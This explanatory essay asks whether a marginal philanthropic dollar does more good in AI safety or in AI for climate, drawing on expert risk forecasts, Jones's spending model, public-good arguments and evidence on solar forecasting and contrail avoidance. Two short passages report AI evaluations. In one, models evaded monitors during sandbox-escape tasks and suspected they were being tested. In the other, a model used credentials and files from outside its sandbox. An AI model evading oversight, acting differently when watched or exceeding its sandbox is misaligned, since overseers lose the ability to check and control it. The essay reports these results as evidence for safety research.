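# AI safety or AI for climate: where an extra philanthropic dollar does more good

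## What is being compared

A donor has $1 million to give to work on artificial intelligence (AI) and has received two proposals, each asking for the full amount. A university group wants to study AI safety by testing whether a model that follows its developers' instructions in testing still follows them in situations nobody tested. A nonprofit wants to build a tool that forecasts how much electricity solar panels will feed into a power grid over the next few hours, so that the grid operator can keep fewer fossil-fuelled plants running in reserve. The donor is cause-neutral, meaning willing to give to whichever problem offers the most good per dollar.

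The two proposals have little in common beyond AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish AI as a tool, which charities apply to existing problems, from AI as a domain, where the technology itself causes the problem. The solar forecast uses AI as a tool, while the university group treats AI as the problem.

### The two fields

AI safety is research, policy work and training of people aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, including loss of human control over them and catastrophic misuse. Much of the research is on alignment, the problem of building AI that follows human intent and stays under human oversight. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a coalition of governments, companies and foundations has put together £27 million for such work, and 60 projects won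 grants from more than 800 applications. One of these projects, at Stanford, tests a training method whose resulting models follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, so the donor's $1 million would be a large grant by that programme's standards. Schmidt Sciences' philanthropic programme *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* is even closer to the university group's proposal, because one of its aims is to explain why safety-trained models still learn goals that fail when conditions change.

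Other safety money pays for people. MATS, an educational nonprofit, runs a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London that gives each fellow a mentor, a $6,400 monthly stipend and a computing budget. Policy is the remaining large category. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, $3 million in general support in 2023 and another $2.5 million in 2024. Smaller sums go to diplomacy among scientists. For example, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $150,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2026.

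AI for climate is the use of machine learning to cut greenhouse gas emissions, adapt to warming or improve climate science. The nonprofit's proposal resembles Quartz Solar, a solar forecasting system that has been running in the control room of Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) since 2025. Conventional weather models update every few hours and miss fast-moving cloud. Quartz Solar adds live satellite images and revises its forecast minute by minute. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) estimates that this saves around 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, because the operator uses last-minute backup plants less often.

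The same nonprofit has a £389,000 project with a local network company to estimate the output of solar panels that don't show up on the company's meters, which The Day After AI's *UK Power Networks Uses AI to Track Unregistered Rooftop Solar* describes. It is also working with Google DeepMind to bring AI weather forecasts to grid operators in Britain and India, as Open Climate Fix's *AI-Based Weather Forecasting is Enabling the Renewable Energy Transition* explains. The field extends beyond electricity, and Campos and Schiff also list forest restoration, wildlife tracking and choosing sites for renewable energy.

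Neither field has clear boundaries, so any estimate of its funding depends on what is counted as part of it. General climate policy does not count as AI for climate because it does not rely on machine learning, though a campaign for a carbon tax or a battery subsidy may cut far more emissions than any forecasting tool.

Work on fairness is harder to classify. Campos and Schiff assign bias and discrimination to AI ethics, a community with its own researchers and donors, but note that it shares some concerns with AI safety, including deception, independent auditing and environmental damage. If AI safety covers only severe harm from advanced systems, a study of biased hiring software falls outside it. Legally required outside audits of AI models might catch both bias and dangerous abilities, and a funder could count support for such a law as either AI ethics or AI safety.

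Energy use in data centres fits neither definition well. It is a harm that AI causes, but not one that involves loss of control or catastrophic misuse. Cutting it helps the climate, yet a cleaner power supply for a data centre involves no machine learning. (Software that learns to cool the building more efficiently would qualify as AI for climate.)

Some grant programmes fit both fields or neither. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* programme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect critical infrastructure that now relies on AI. Testing a power grid's forecasting software, the kind of product the nonprofit makes, might qualify as safety work under that programme. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to spend $10–30 million on how AI affects health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity*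 (2026) notes that the call is not for building new AI tools. Much of that money would count as neither AI safety nor AI for climate.

### The next dollar, and the money that would have come anyway

Reports of what a field has achieved usually describe its average value, which is all the good done so far divided by all the dollars spent. The donor needs to know the marginal value, the good that the next dollar will do, and this can be very different from the average. The donor also has to subtract whatever would have happened without the gift, which economists call the counterfactual.

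Suppose, with invented figures, that funders have given $4 million to solar forecasting and that the resulting tools save 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, an average of 100,000 tonnes per million dollars. The early money went to the grids with the most solar power and the worst forecasts. The next $1 million would go to a grid whose forecasts are already decent, and would save 40,000 tonnes a year. Suppose also that there is a 75% chance the grid's operator would buy the tool itself if the donor said no. The expected effect of the gift is then a quarter of 40,000, or 10,000 tonnes a year, which is a tenth of the average.

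That figure slightly undervalues the gift, because when the operator would have paid anyway, the gift frees that money for other spending, some of which will do good. In an essay on the value of research, Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggests counting freed money at a discount that reflects how well its owner is likely to use it. For a malaria vaccine, he tries 80 cents on the dollar.

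He also points out that research that isn't funded now usually gets done later. If the operator were certain to buy the tool in two years anyway, the gift would save 80,000 tonnes over those two years and nothing after that.

Other funders do step in. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* page lists £500,000 of spending on the British solar tool from an innovation allowance, and Google's charitable arm gave another £500,000 for the same line of work, according to Solar Power Portal's *National Grid ESO team up with Open Climate Fix*. A donor who offered to fund that tool in that control room today would add very little. A donor who funded the first prototype, before the operator took an interest, might have been the reason the tool exists, or might only have made it available sooner.

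The same subtraction applies to AI safety. MATS reports that 75% of the fellows who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. A donor should subtract those who would be working there without the fellowship, and there are surely some, since people who apply to such a programme already lean towards the field. A gift can also change what other funders do. Cotton-Barratt expects little reaction in the very short run. Later, a gift may attract money by showing that an area is worthwhile, or deter it by using up the best opportunities. For simplicity, he assumes no reaction.

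### Three factors

Nobody can observe the marginal value of a dollar directly, so people who compare causes break it into parts that they have some hope of estimating:

$$\frac{\text{good}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{percentage increase in resources}} \times \frac{\text{percentage increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

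The factors on the right are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. "Share of problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness in the same way, which leaves good per extra dollar. Neglectedness is one divided by the total resources already going to the problem. If the world spends R dollars on it, one more dollar raises spending by a fraction 1/R, or 100/R per cent.

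For example, suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth $10 billion, so each 1% solved is worth $100 million. The world spends $100 million a year on it, and a 1% rise in spending would solve another 0.1% of it. An extra $1 million is a 1% rise, so it would solve 0.1% of the problem and do $10 million of good, or $10 per dollar. If the world were already spending $10 billion a year, the same $1 million would be a 0.01% rise, so it would solve 0.001% of the problem and do $100,000 of good, or 10 cents per dollar.

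The hundredfold drop in that example depends on tractability staying the same at both levels of spending. This assumption, known as logarithmic returns, is an empirical one and doesn't follow from the algebra. Because the middle terms cancel, the identity holds for any problem and any numbers (except where nobody has spent anything, since 1/R is then undefined), so it can help organise the estimates but can't make them more accurate.

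The comparison also goes wrong if the problem is defined differently from one factor to the next. 80,000 Hours warns in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and that narrow, well-chosen problems tend to look better than broad ones. For example, dividing the scale of climate change as a whole by the funding for AI for climate alone will give a far too favourable answer, unless the tractability estimate reflects how little of the whole problem machine learning can solve.

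R can mean either this year's spending or the running total of everything spent to date. Cotton-Barratt uses the running total when one funder pays for everything and annual spending when there are other funders. By his formula, the running total is 21 times annual spending in a field that has always grown by 5% a year, but only 3 times in one that has always grown by 50% a year. Using the running total instead of annual spending can therefore shift a comparison between two such fields by a factor of seven in favour of the faster-growing one.

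The method is about a decade old. GiveWell (2013), a charity evaluator, announced that its GiveWell Labs project, which later became Open Philanthropy, would look for promising causes instead of charities, especially causes with unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. Climate change was among the first causes its staff examined. The EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry credits the original version to Holden Karnofsky, who worked on GiveWell Labs, and the version with cancelling units to Cotton-Barratt in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published the second version. When it rewrote its approach to comparing problems, it replaced a loose score for tractability with a definite measure, the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve.

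Cotton-Barratt also reached nearly the same product by modelling research on a problem of unknown difficulty. In his model, the value of an extra dollar is kB/z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the money spent so far and k measures tractability. He took the agreement as some evidence that the method is robust. Of the donor's two proposals, I would rely on it more for the university group's study, which fits his model, than for installing a proven forecasting tool on one more grid. He excludes work that scales up something of roughly known cost-effectiveness, such as handing out bednets, and the installation looks much more like that kind of work.

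Grantmakers apply the factors more loosely than the equation suggests. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes them as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. It says the organisation now puts much more weight on importance (its word for scale) than it used to, and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to judge in advance. The organisation still uses neglectedness to find gaps. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding. If the two were equally tractable and deaths were the right measure of scale, then under the equation the next research dollar would be about twelve times as valuable in tuberculosis.

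People who apply the same reasoning to the donor's two proposals have reached three positions. Some hold that the next dollar does more good in AI safety, because the stakes are larger and AI for climate already attracts large investment. Others would spend it on AI for climate, and others would fund both or deny that donors face this choice. They disagree about how much money each field already receives, whether that money makes further donations less valuable, how much more money AI safety can use well, and how to weigh a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe against a tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the air.

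## The case for AI safety

People who would give the next dollar to AI safety usually argue from four premises:

1. AI is likely enough to cause a catastrophe for the risk to matter.
2. The catastrophe would cost so much that even a slightly lower chance of it is worth a great deal.
3. Money can lower the chance.
4. Few others will pay, so a donor's dollar adds to the total instead of replacing someone else's.

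Premises 1 to 3 give somebody a reason to spend, perhaps a government. Premise 4 turns that into a reason for a donor.

The case for AI safety doesn't depend on appeals to existential risk or future people, though many supporters also make them. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which would mean a huge number of future people never live. Shulman and Thornley, in a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They point out that the appeal to future people would justify cutting the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which no democratic government could accept as policy.

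### How likely a catastrophe is

The latest forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts, which answered questions in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* counts as a catastrophe any event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert (the one in the middle when all the answers are in order) gave these probabilities that AI would cause one:

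| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In the rapid case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI.

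So a lot depends on which column is closer to the truth, and the panel gives no clear answer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel's forecasts, found that the vast majority fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the experts also disagreed widely. Roughly half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty.

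Other surveys give much higher numbers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody takes new precautions. The highest reported figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or only $100 billion in losses, and a bad enough cyberattack might cause those losses without killing anyone.

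Even allowing for that, the two groups of experts don't quite agree. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about AI events that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is less than the other group's figure for dangerous capabilities alone. Part of the gap may be because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

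*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the best-known survey of AI researchers, collected forecasts from 2,778 of them in October 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI causes human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%.

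Critics have attacked this survey for its wording and for its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays the complaint that speculative scenarios draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and lost privacy. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that it had asked about extinction in four different ways, and that the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. That answers the complaint about wording fairly well, but every version still mentioned extinction. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that when it asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI, most didn't mention an existential threat. The two results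 are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about present-day fraud.

AI researchers' warnings have become sharper in 2026. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News (2026). More than half of AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models, according to Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. These are still opinions, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that nobody has a scientific way to determine the odds, and that some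 people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others mean something less.

Tests of AI models give some support to the worry. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers lose one of their main checks. When the institute told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models evaded detection more often than older ones if the monitor saw only their actions. One unreleased model also considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour there weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The models in the sandbox tests were following instructions, so these results don't show an AI trying to escape human control on its own, but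 they suggest that such an attempt would be harder to spot than it would have been a year or two ago.

### What it would be worth to avoid one

The economist Charles Jones has made the most explicit attempt to turn premises 2 and 3 into a dollar figure. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the $10 million that US government agencies routinely use as the value of a life when they set safety rules. The figure reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100 people would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

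If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person faces a 1% mortality risk, so by this reasoning each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid it. That is more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it comes to 5–10% of income a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

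Being willing to pay that much to remove a risk doesn't help if the money can't remove it. Jones therefore adds a formula for how spending lowers the risk. With his symbols slightly rearranged, the risk that remains is

$$\delta = \delta_0\left[(1-\varphi) + \varphi\,(1-\xi)^{Ts}\right]$$

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and T is the number of years until the danger strikes or passes. The country spends a share s of its GDP each year, so Ts is the total spent, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that one year of GDP would eliminate. Jones then solves for the s at which one more dollar spent on safety is worth as much as one more dollar of consumption.

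In his baseline, the initial risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and a year's GDP would eliminate half of that half, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Less favourable assumptions lower the answer, but not to anything small:

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations | Changed to | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
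|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk | 1% | 0–2% | 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Removable share | 50% | 0–100% | 20% | 5.9 |
| Effectiveness of a year's GDP | 50% | 0–99% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million | $5 million | 8.3 |
| Length of risky period | 10 years | 5–20 years | 20 years | 10.2 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew all five assumptions at random from those ranges. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). These estimates exclude any benefit to future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population nearly doubles the baseline estimate, to 29.5%.

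In a third of the runs, however, the best spending was zero. That happens when, approximately,

$$\xi \times T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the expected value of the lives at stake in the removable part of the risk, again counted in years of GDP. After discounting, a 40-year-old American's remaining life will be worth roughly 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives. If the risk is 1% and half of it is removable, WTP is 120 × 1% × ½, or 0.6. Multiplying by ξ = ½ and T = 10 gives 3, which means that the first dollar of safety spending buys about $3 worth of expected life. If spending were five times less effective, the first dollar would buy only 60 cents' worth and would not be worth spending. The same would be true if the removable share were five times smaller or the initial risk were 0.1%. Optimal spending is above zero but below 1% of GDP in fewer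 than 2% of the model's runs.

The expert panel's forecasts fall on both sides of that line. Suppose the catastrophe comes around 2050 and kills a tenth of humanity, the smallest toll the panel would count. The 5% probability under rapid progress then means a mortality risk of 0.5%. Jones's formula, with a 20-year period and his other baseline values, gives spending of about 6% of GDP a year. The 1% probability under slow progress means a mortality risk of 0.1%, and the formula gives zero. A catastrophe that killed everyone would justify heavy spending in both cases. The spending that Jones's formula justifies therefore depends on how fast AI progresses and how deadly the catastrophe would be.

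Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises other doubts in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He calls Jones's paper admirably bold but observes that everyone knew what the money was buying in the pandemic, while it is less clear what the investment would be for AI. Most proposals for reducing the danger also change how fast companies develop AI, so a society can't choose its safety spending separately from its AI progress, as it can in Jones's model. Lashkari also compares AI with climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the catastrophes more concrete. The United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on preventing climate catastrophes, around the bottom of the range Jones recommends for AI.

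I find the effectiveness parameter the weakest part of the model. Neither Jones nor anyone else has data from which to estimate what spending a year's GDP on safety work would achieve, so there is only expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts to imagine that the world adopts pragmatic precautions, and the number of risks the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. Those five still included dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, so the experts expect precautions to help least with the risks that AI safety donors most want to reduce.

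Jones estimates how much a whole society should spend, while a donor wants to know what the next $1 million will do. Some advocates move quickly from the first question to the second. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by Impatient_Longtermist (2025), uses Jones's total to argue that the field should have over a thousand times its present money (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). Even if that's right, it only shows that the next dollar produces more than a dollar of benefit. In Jones's baseline it produces about $3, which would be a good return for a government but isn't obviously good for a donor who can choose among all the world's problems.

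Two things could make the donor's return much higher. Jones counts only American lives, and a cause-neutral donor would count everyone's. His formula also spreads the benefit over trillions of dollars, so the first $100 million achieves hardly more than the next. If returns are logarithmic instead, the early dollars do far more good than his model implies. But the return could also be lower, because a charity can waste its money or pay for work that someone else was about to fund, and his model accounts for neither.

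### Who else would pay

Premise 4 depends on the idea of a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A grid operator that uses AI to improve its solar forecasts burns less fuel in reserve plants, and an airline that uses AI to plan more efficient routes buys less fuel. Both keep the savings, so they have a reason to buy the tool without a donor's help. But when a company makes a powerful AI system less likely to cause a catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers or shareholders.

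A hypothetical example shows how much more a safety method can be worth to the public than to a company. Suppose a method costs $50 million and lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the method is worth $3.4 billion to 340 million Americans. A company worth $1 trillion would also lose everything in an extinction, but lowering that risk by one in a million is worth only $1 million to it. The company therefore has no financial reason to pay $50 million for the method, even though the method's value to Americans is 68 times its cost.

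Competition makes this worse. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had slowed down together. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, even though the heads of rival companies are now asking for restraint.

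The obvious reply is that AI companies have good commercial and legal reasons to pay for safety themselves. Businesses don't want software agents that ignore instructions or leak files, and a company whose model seems dangerous may lose the right to sell it. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey completed just before the suspension, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

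AI companies do fix some dangerous behaviour. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that in Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%. A donor who funded that improvement would probably have paid for work the company was going to do anyway.

The reply works best for faults that customers or regulators can see. It is weaker for research that would help every company equally, for outside checks on a company's claims, and for work on dangers that might appear only in later systems. A company may also be much more willing to fund research that makes it safer to sell its models sooner than research that might show it should stop. The public-good argument therefore supports some AI safety work much more strongly than other work, and a donor should ask whether an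 AI company would want each proposal's result enough to pay for it. The university group's proposal falls somewhere in between.

A cooler climate is also a public good. The grid operator saves money by using less fuel but gets almost nothing for the carbon dioxide it keeps out of the air. A private buyer may pay for a tool that saves money as well as cutting emissions, but a tool that only cuts emissions needs a donor or a government just as much as safety research does. Premise 4 therefore favours AI safety only over the profitable part of AI for climate.

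### Would safe AI solve the climate problem anyway?

Some supporters of AI safety also argue that their work helps the climate. If people build advanced AI safely, it could do decades of research in a few years and find much better batteries, solar cells or ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Jones mentions "nearly free clean energy" among the possible results. On this view, a donor who cares about the climate should fund AI safety first.

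Even if the prediction that safe advanced AI will bring cheap clean energy is right, it adds less to the value of a safety gift than it seems to. A gift that raises the chance of a safe outcome by one in a million gets credit for only one millionth of the climate benefit. The prediction is a stronger reason to discount gifts to AI for climate, because avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2050 matters less if cheap clean energy was coming by then anyway. It hardly affects the value of avoiding a tonne this year.

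Critics also doubt the prediction. Many ways of cutting emissions already exist, but deployment and politics hold them back. A new solar cell still needs factories, land, permits and a grid connection, and a carbon tax needs votes. Supporters can answer that sufficiently cheap energy would win over many of its opponents, and that in the panel's rapid scenario AI can also do physical work, including construction. That might speed up building a lot, but it would do less to settle a planning dispute or to sway a government that depends on oil revenue.

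Warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. They add roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so waiting ten years for a better technology means another 400 billion tonnes. AI might later make it cheap to remove some of that from the air, but it couldn't restore an extinct species or undo the deaths in earlier heatwaves.

Advanced AI may also come late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* cites early 2026 forecasts for the arrival of superintelligence by two people known for expecting fast AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and 2195, and Eli Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Progress since then has been quick, which favours the early dates, but a climate plan that depends on them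 would fail badly if superintelligence arrived late.

Safety work could itself delay advanced AI. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for governments and companies to be able to slow AI development deliberately. If donors help create that ability and governments use it, the world may be safer, but it will wait longer for whatever advanced AI could do about the climate.

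## The case for AI for climate

Climate change is already doing damage, so the case for AI for climate doesn't have to start by estimating whether the harm will happen. Donors can also find out fairly quickly whether a tool works. A grid operator can compare a new forecast with the old one every day, and a satellite can show whether a rerouted plane left a contrail. Some useful tools have no paying customer, so donors have the same reason to fund them that premise 4 gives for funding AI safety.

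Quick results are a better argument for AI for climate than the certainty of harm from warming. They let donors drop what fails and repeat what works, while someone who pays for research on loss of control may never learn whether it lowered the risk. The certainty of harm matters less because the effect of a gift is still uncertain. A forecast, for example, saves nothing if no operator uses it. A cause-neutral donor also has no reason to prefer a small, sure benefit to an unlikely one with a higher expected value.

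### How much AI could cut emissions

The early estimates came from AI companies working with consultants, Microsoft with PwC and Google with BCG. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, made a new one at the London School of Economics (LSE) and the consultancy Systemiq. They concluded that by 2035 AI could cut emissions by 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes a year in three sectors that produce nearly half the world's total. (These are tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other causes of warming into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect.)

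| Sector | Emissions in 2023, billion tonnes | What AI would do | Cut in 2035, billion tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 15.3 | Forecast supply and demand, manage grids | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Make substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9–3.0 |
| Light road vehicles | 3.2 | Fill shared cars, find cheaper batteries, site chargers | 0.5–0.6 |

The paper estimates how fast cleaner products spread by assuming that adoption follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills up. It rates each product's affordability, attractiveness and accessibility on a five-step scale and weights the ratings differently in each sector (price counts most for power, for example). It then uses the history of similar technologies to turn each score into a market share. It does this for 2035 with and without AI and takes the difference as AI's contribution.

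Meat and dairy substitutes reach a market share of 18–33% with AI, compared with 8–14% without it. In a "highly ambitious" scenario, where AI also makes every substitute as cheap as real meat and dairy, the share reaches 27–50%. AI hardly changes how many solar panels and wind turbines people install, since these are already cheap. The saving in the power sector comes from assuming that AI raises their load factor (the share of their maximum output that they deliver) by up to 20%.

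Meat and dairy account for 2.1 of the 2.2 billion tonnes between the low total and the high one, so the range mostly reflects how good and how cheap AI can make imitation meat and dairy products. Outsiders can't easily check the ratings, because the data behind them are available only on request. The estimate also ignores rebound effects, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, and any use of AI that raises emissions, such as finding oil. On the other hand, it leaves out any savings in other sectors.

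Stern and colleagues compare these savings with the emissions from the electricity that data centres will use for all AI, including chatbots, which they estimate at 0.4–1.6 billion tonnes a year in 2035. They multiplied three forecasts of power use by the world's average emissions per unit of electricity under three energy scenarios. In the worst combination, AI saves 3.2 billion tonnes and emits 1.6 billion, which is still a net cut.

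The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects less from AI. Its *AI and climate change* (2025) puts the potential saving at 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, about 4% of today's emissions from burning fuel. This covers only existing tools, such as software that adjusts a building's heating or the fuel mix in a cement plant. The estimate also assumes that many of the barriers to using them disappear, as the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* explains. The agency warns that there is "no momentum" behind such wide adoption and that the total effect could be marginal. It adds that driverless cars might draw people away from public transport, which would reduce the savings Stern and colleagues expect from shared cars.

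The IEA's figures for data-centre emissions are lower too. Data centres account for about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year today, and AI is only part of what they run. An April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects around 350 million tonnes in 2035, slightly below the bottom of Stern and colleagues' range.

The same update estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035, but that faster economic growth due to AI could raise energy demand by 1–4%. This extra demand might cancel the savings, even without counting the energy that data centres use.

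### What Joshi's review refutes

Technology companies often cite AI's climate benefits when critics complain about data centres. *The AI climate hoax* (February 2026), by the independent analyst Ketan Joshi, examined 154 claims of climate benefits from companies such as Google and Microsoft and institutions such as the IEA. Only 26% cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence, according to CAAD's *36% of claims that AI benefits the climate did not cite any evidence*. The rest relied on sources such as corporate reports, news articles and unpublished research.

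Six environmental groups commissioned and published the review: Beyond Fossil Fuels, Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition, the Green Web Foundation and Stand.earth. Several campaign against fossil fuels or for tighter rules on data centres, so they have a stake in the result, just as the technology companies have a stake in their own results.

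CAAD's headline describes 74% of the claims as "unproven", but this only means that they didn't cite a published academic paper. A power company's own records of the fuel it saved would fail that test, while Stern and colleagues' estimate would pass, even though more than half of their highest figure depends on foods that haven't been invented yet. Joshi's percentages therefore measure how well companies support their claims, not whether the tools work. Desmarais notes in *AI greenwashing* that the review itself doesn't deny that AI has climate benefits.

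The review seriously weakens some claims. Joshi traced Google's claim that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030 to a 2021 blog post in which BCG extrapolated from its experience with clients. He also found that most of the claimed benefits come from older, smaller kinds of machine learning, while most of the new harm probably comes from consumer chatbots and image generators. He found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. A company therefore can't justify a gas-powered data centre for chatbots by citing the benefits of other AI systems, such as those that forecast floods.

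The case for the donor's nonprofit is stronger because its solar forecast uses a small model rather than a chatbot, so it doesn't depend on the data-centre boom and would add almost nothing to it. But Joshi also finds the evidence for smaller tools weak, so the donor should ask what any project has measured.

Joshi's percentages and the global estimates of billions of tonnes don't measure the effect of another $1 million. A grant to help operators adopt AI changes little if they will adopt it anyway to save money, however large the total saving. If missing skills and closed data hold them back, as the IEA believes, paying for one more model won't help much either. Two projects with published results show how much a grant's effect depends on these details.

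### Steering aircraft around contrails

When a plane flies through air that is cold and humid enough, ice forms on the soot from its engines and leaves a contrail, a thin cloud that can trap heat. Contrails cause 1–2% of global warming, according to Contrails.org, a research nonprofit in the Breakthrough Energy group that Bill Gates founded. A small minority of flights cause most of this warming, and a modest change of altitude is often enough to avoid the humid layer, but it is hard to predict where that layer will be.

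Google trained a model on satellite images of past contrails to predict, from an ordinary weather forecast, where new ones will form. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the model on American Airlines flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each route to a treatment or control group. If a flight in the treatment group seemed likely to cause warming equivalent to at least 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the planning software offered the dispatcher an alternative route, calculated by counting each tonne as a $50 cost. Dispatchers could ignore the alternative. Afterwards, an automated system matched contrails in satellite images to individual flights.

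Across all 1,232 eligible flights in the treatment group, contrails fell by 11.6% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 2.1–20.3%). Dispatchers chose the alternative plan for only 190 of those flights, and crews flew 112 of them as planned. Contrails fell by 62% on those 112 flights.

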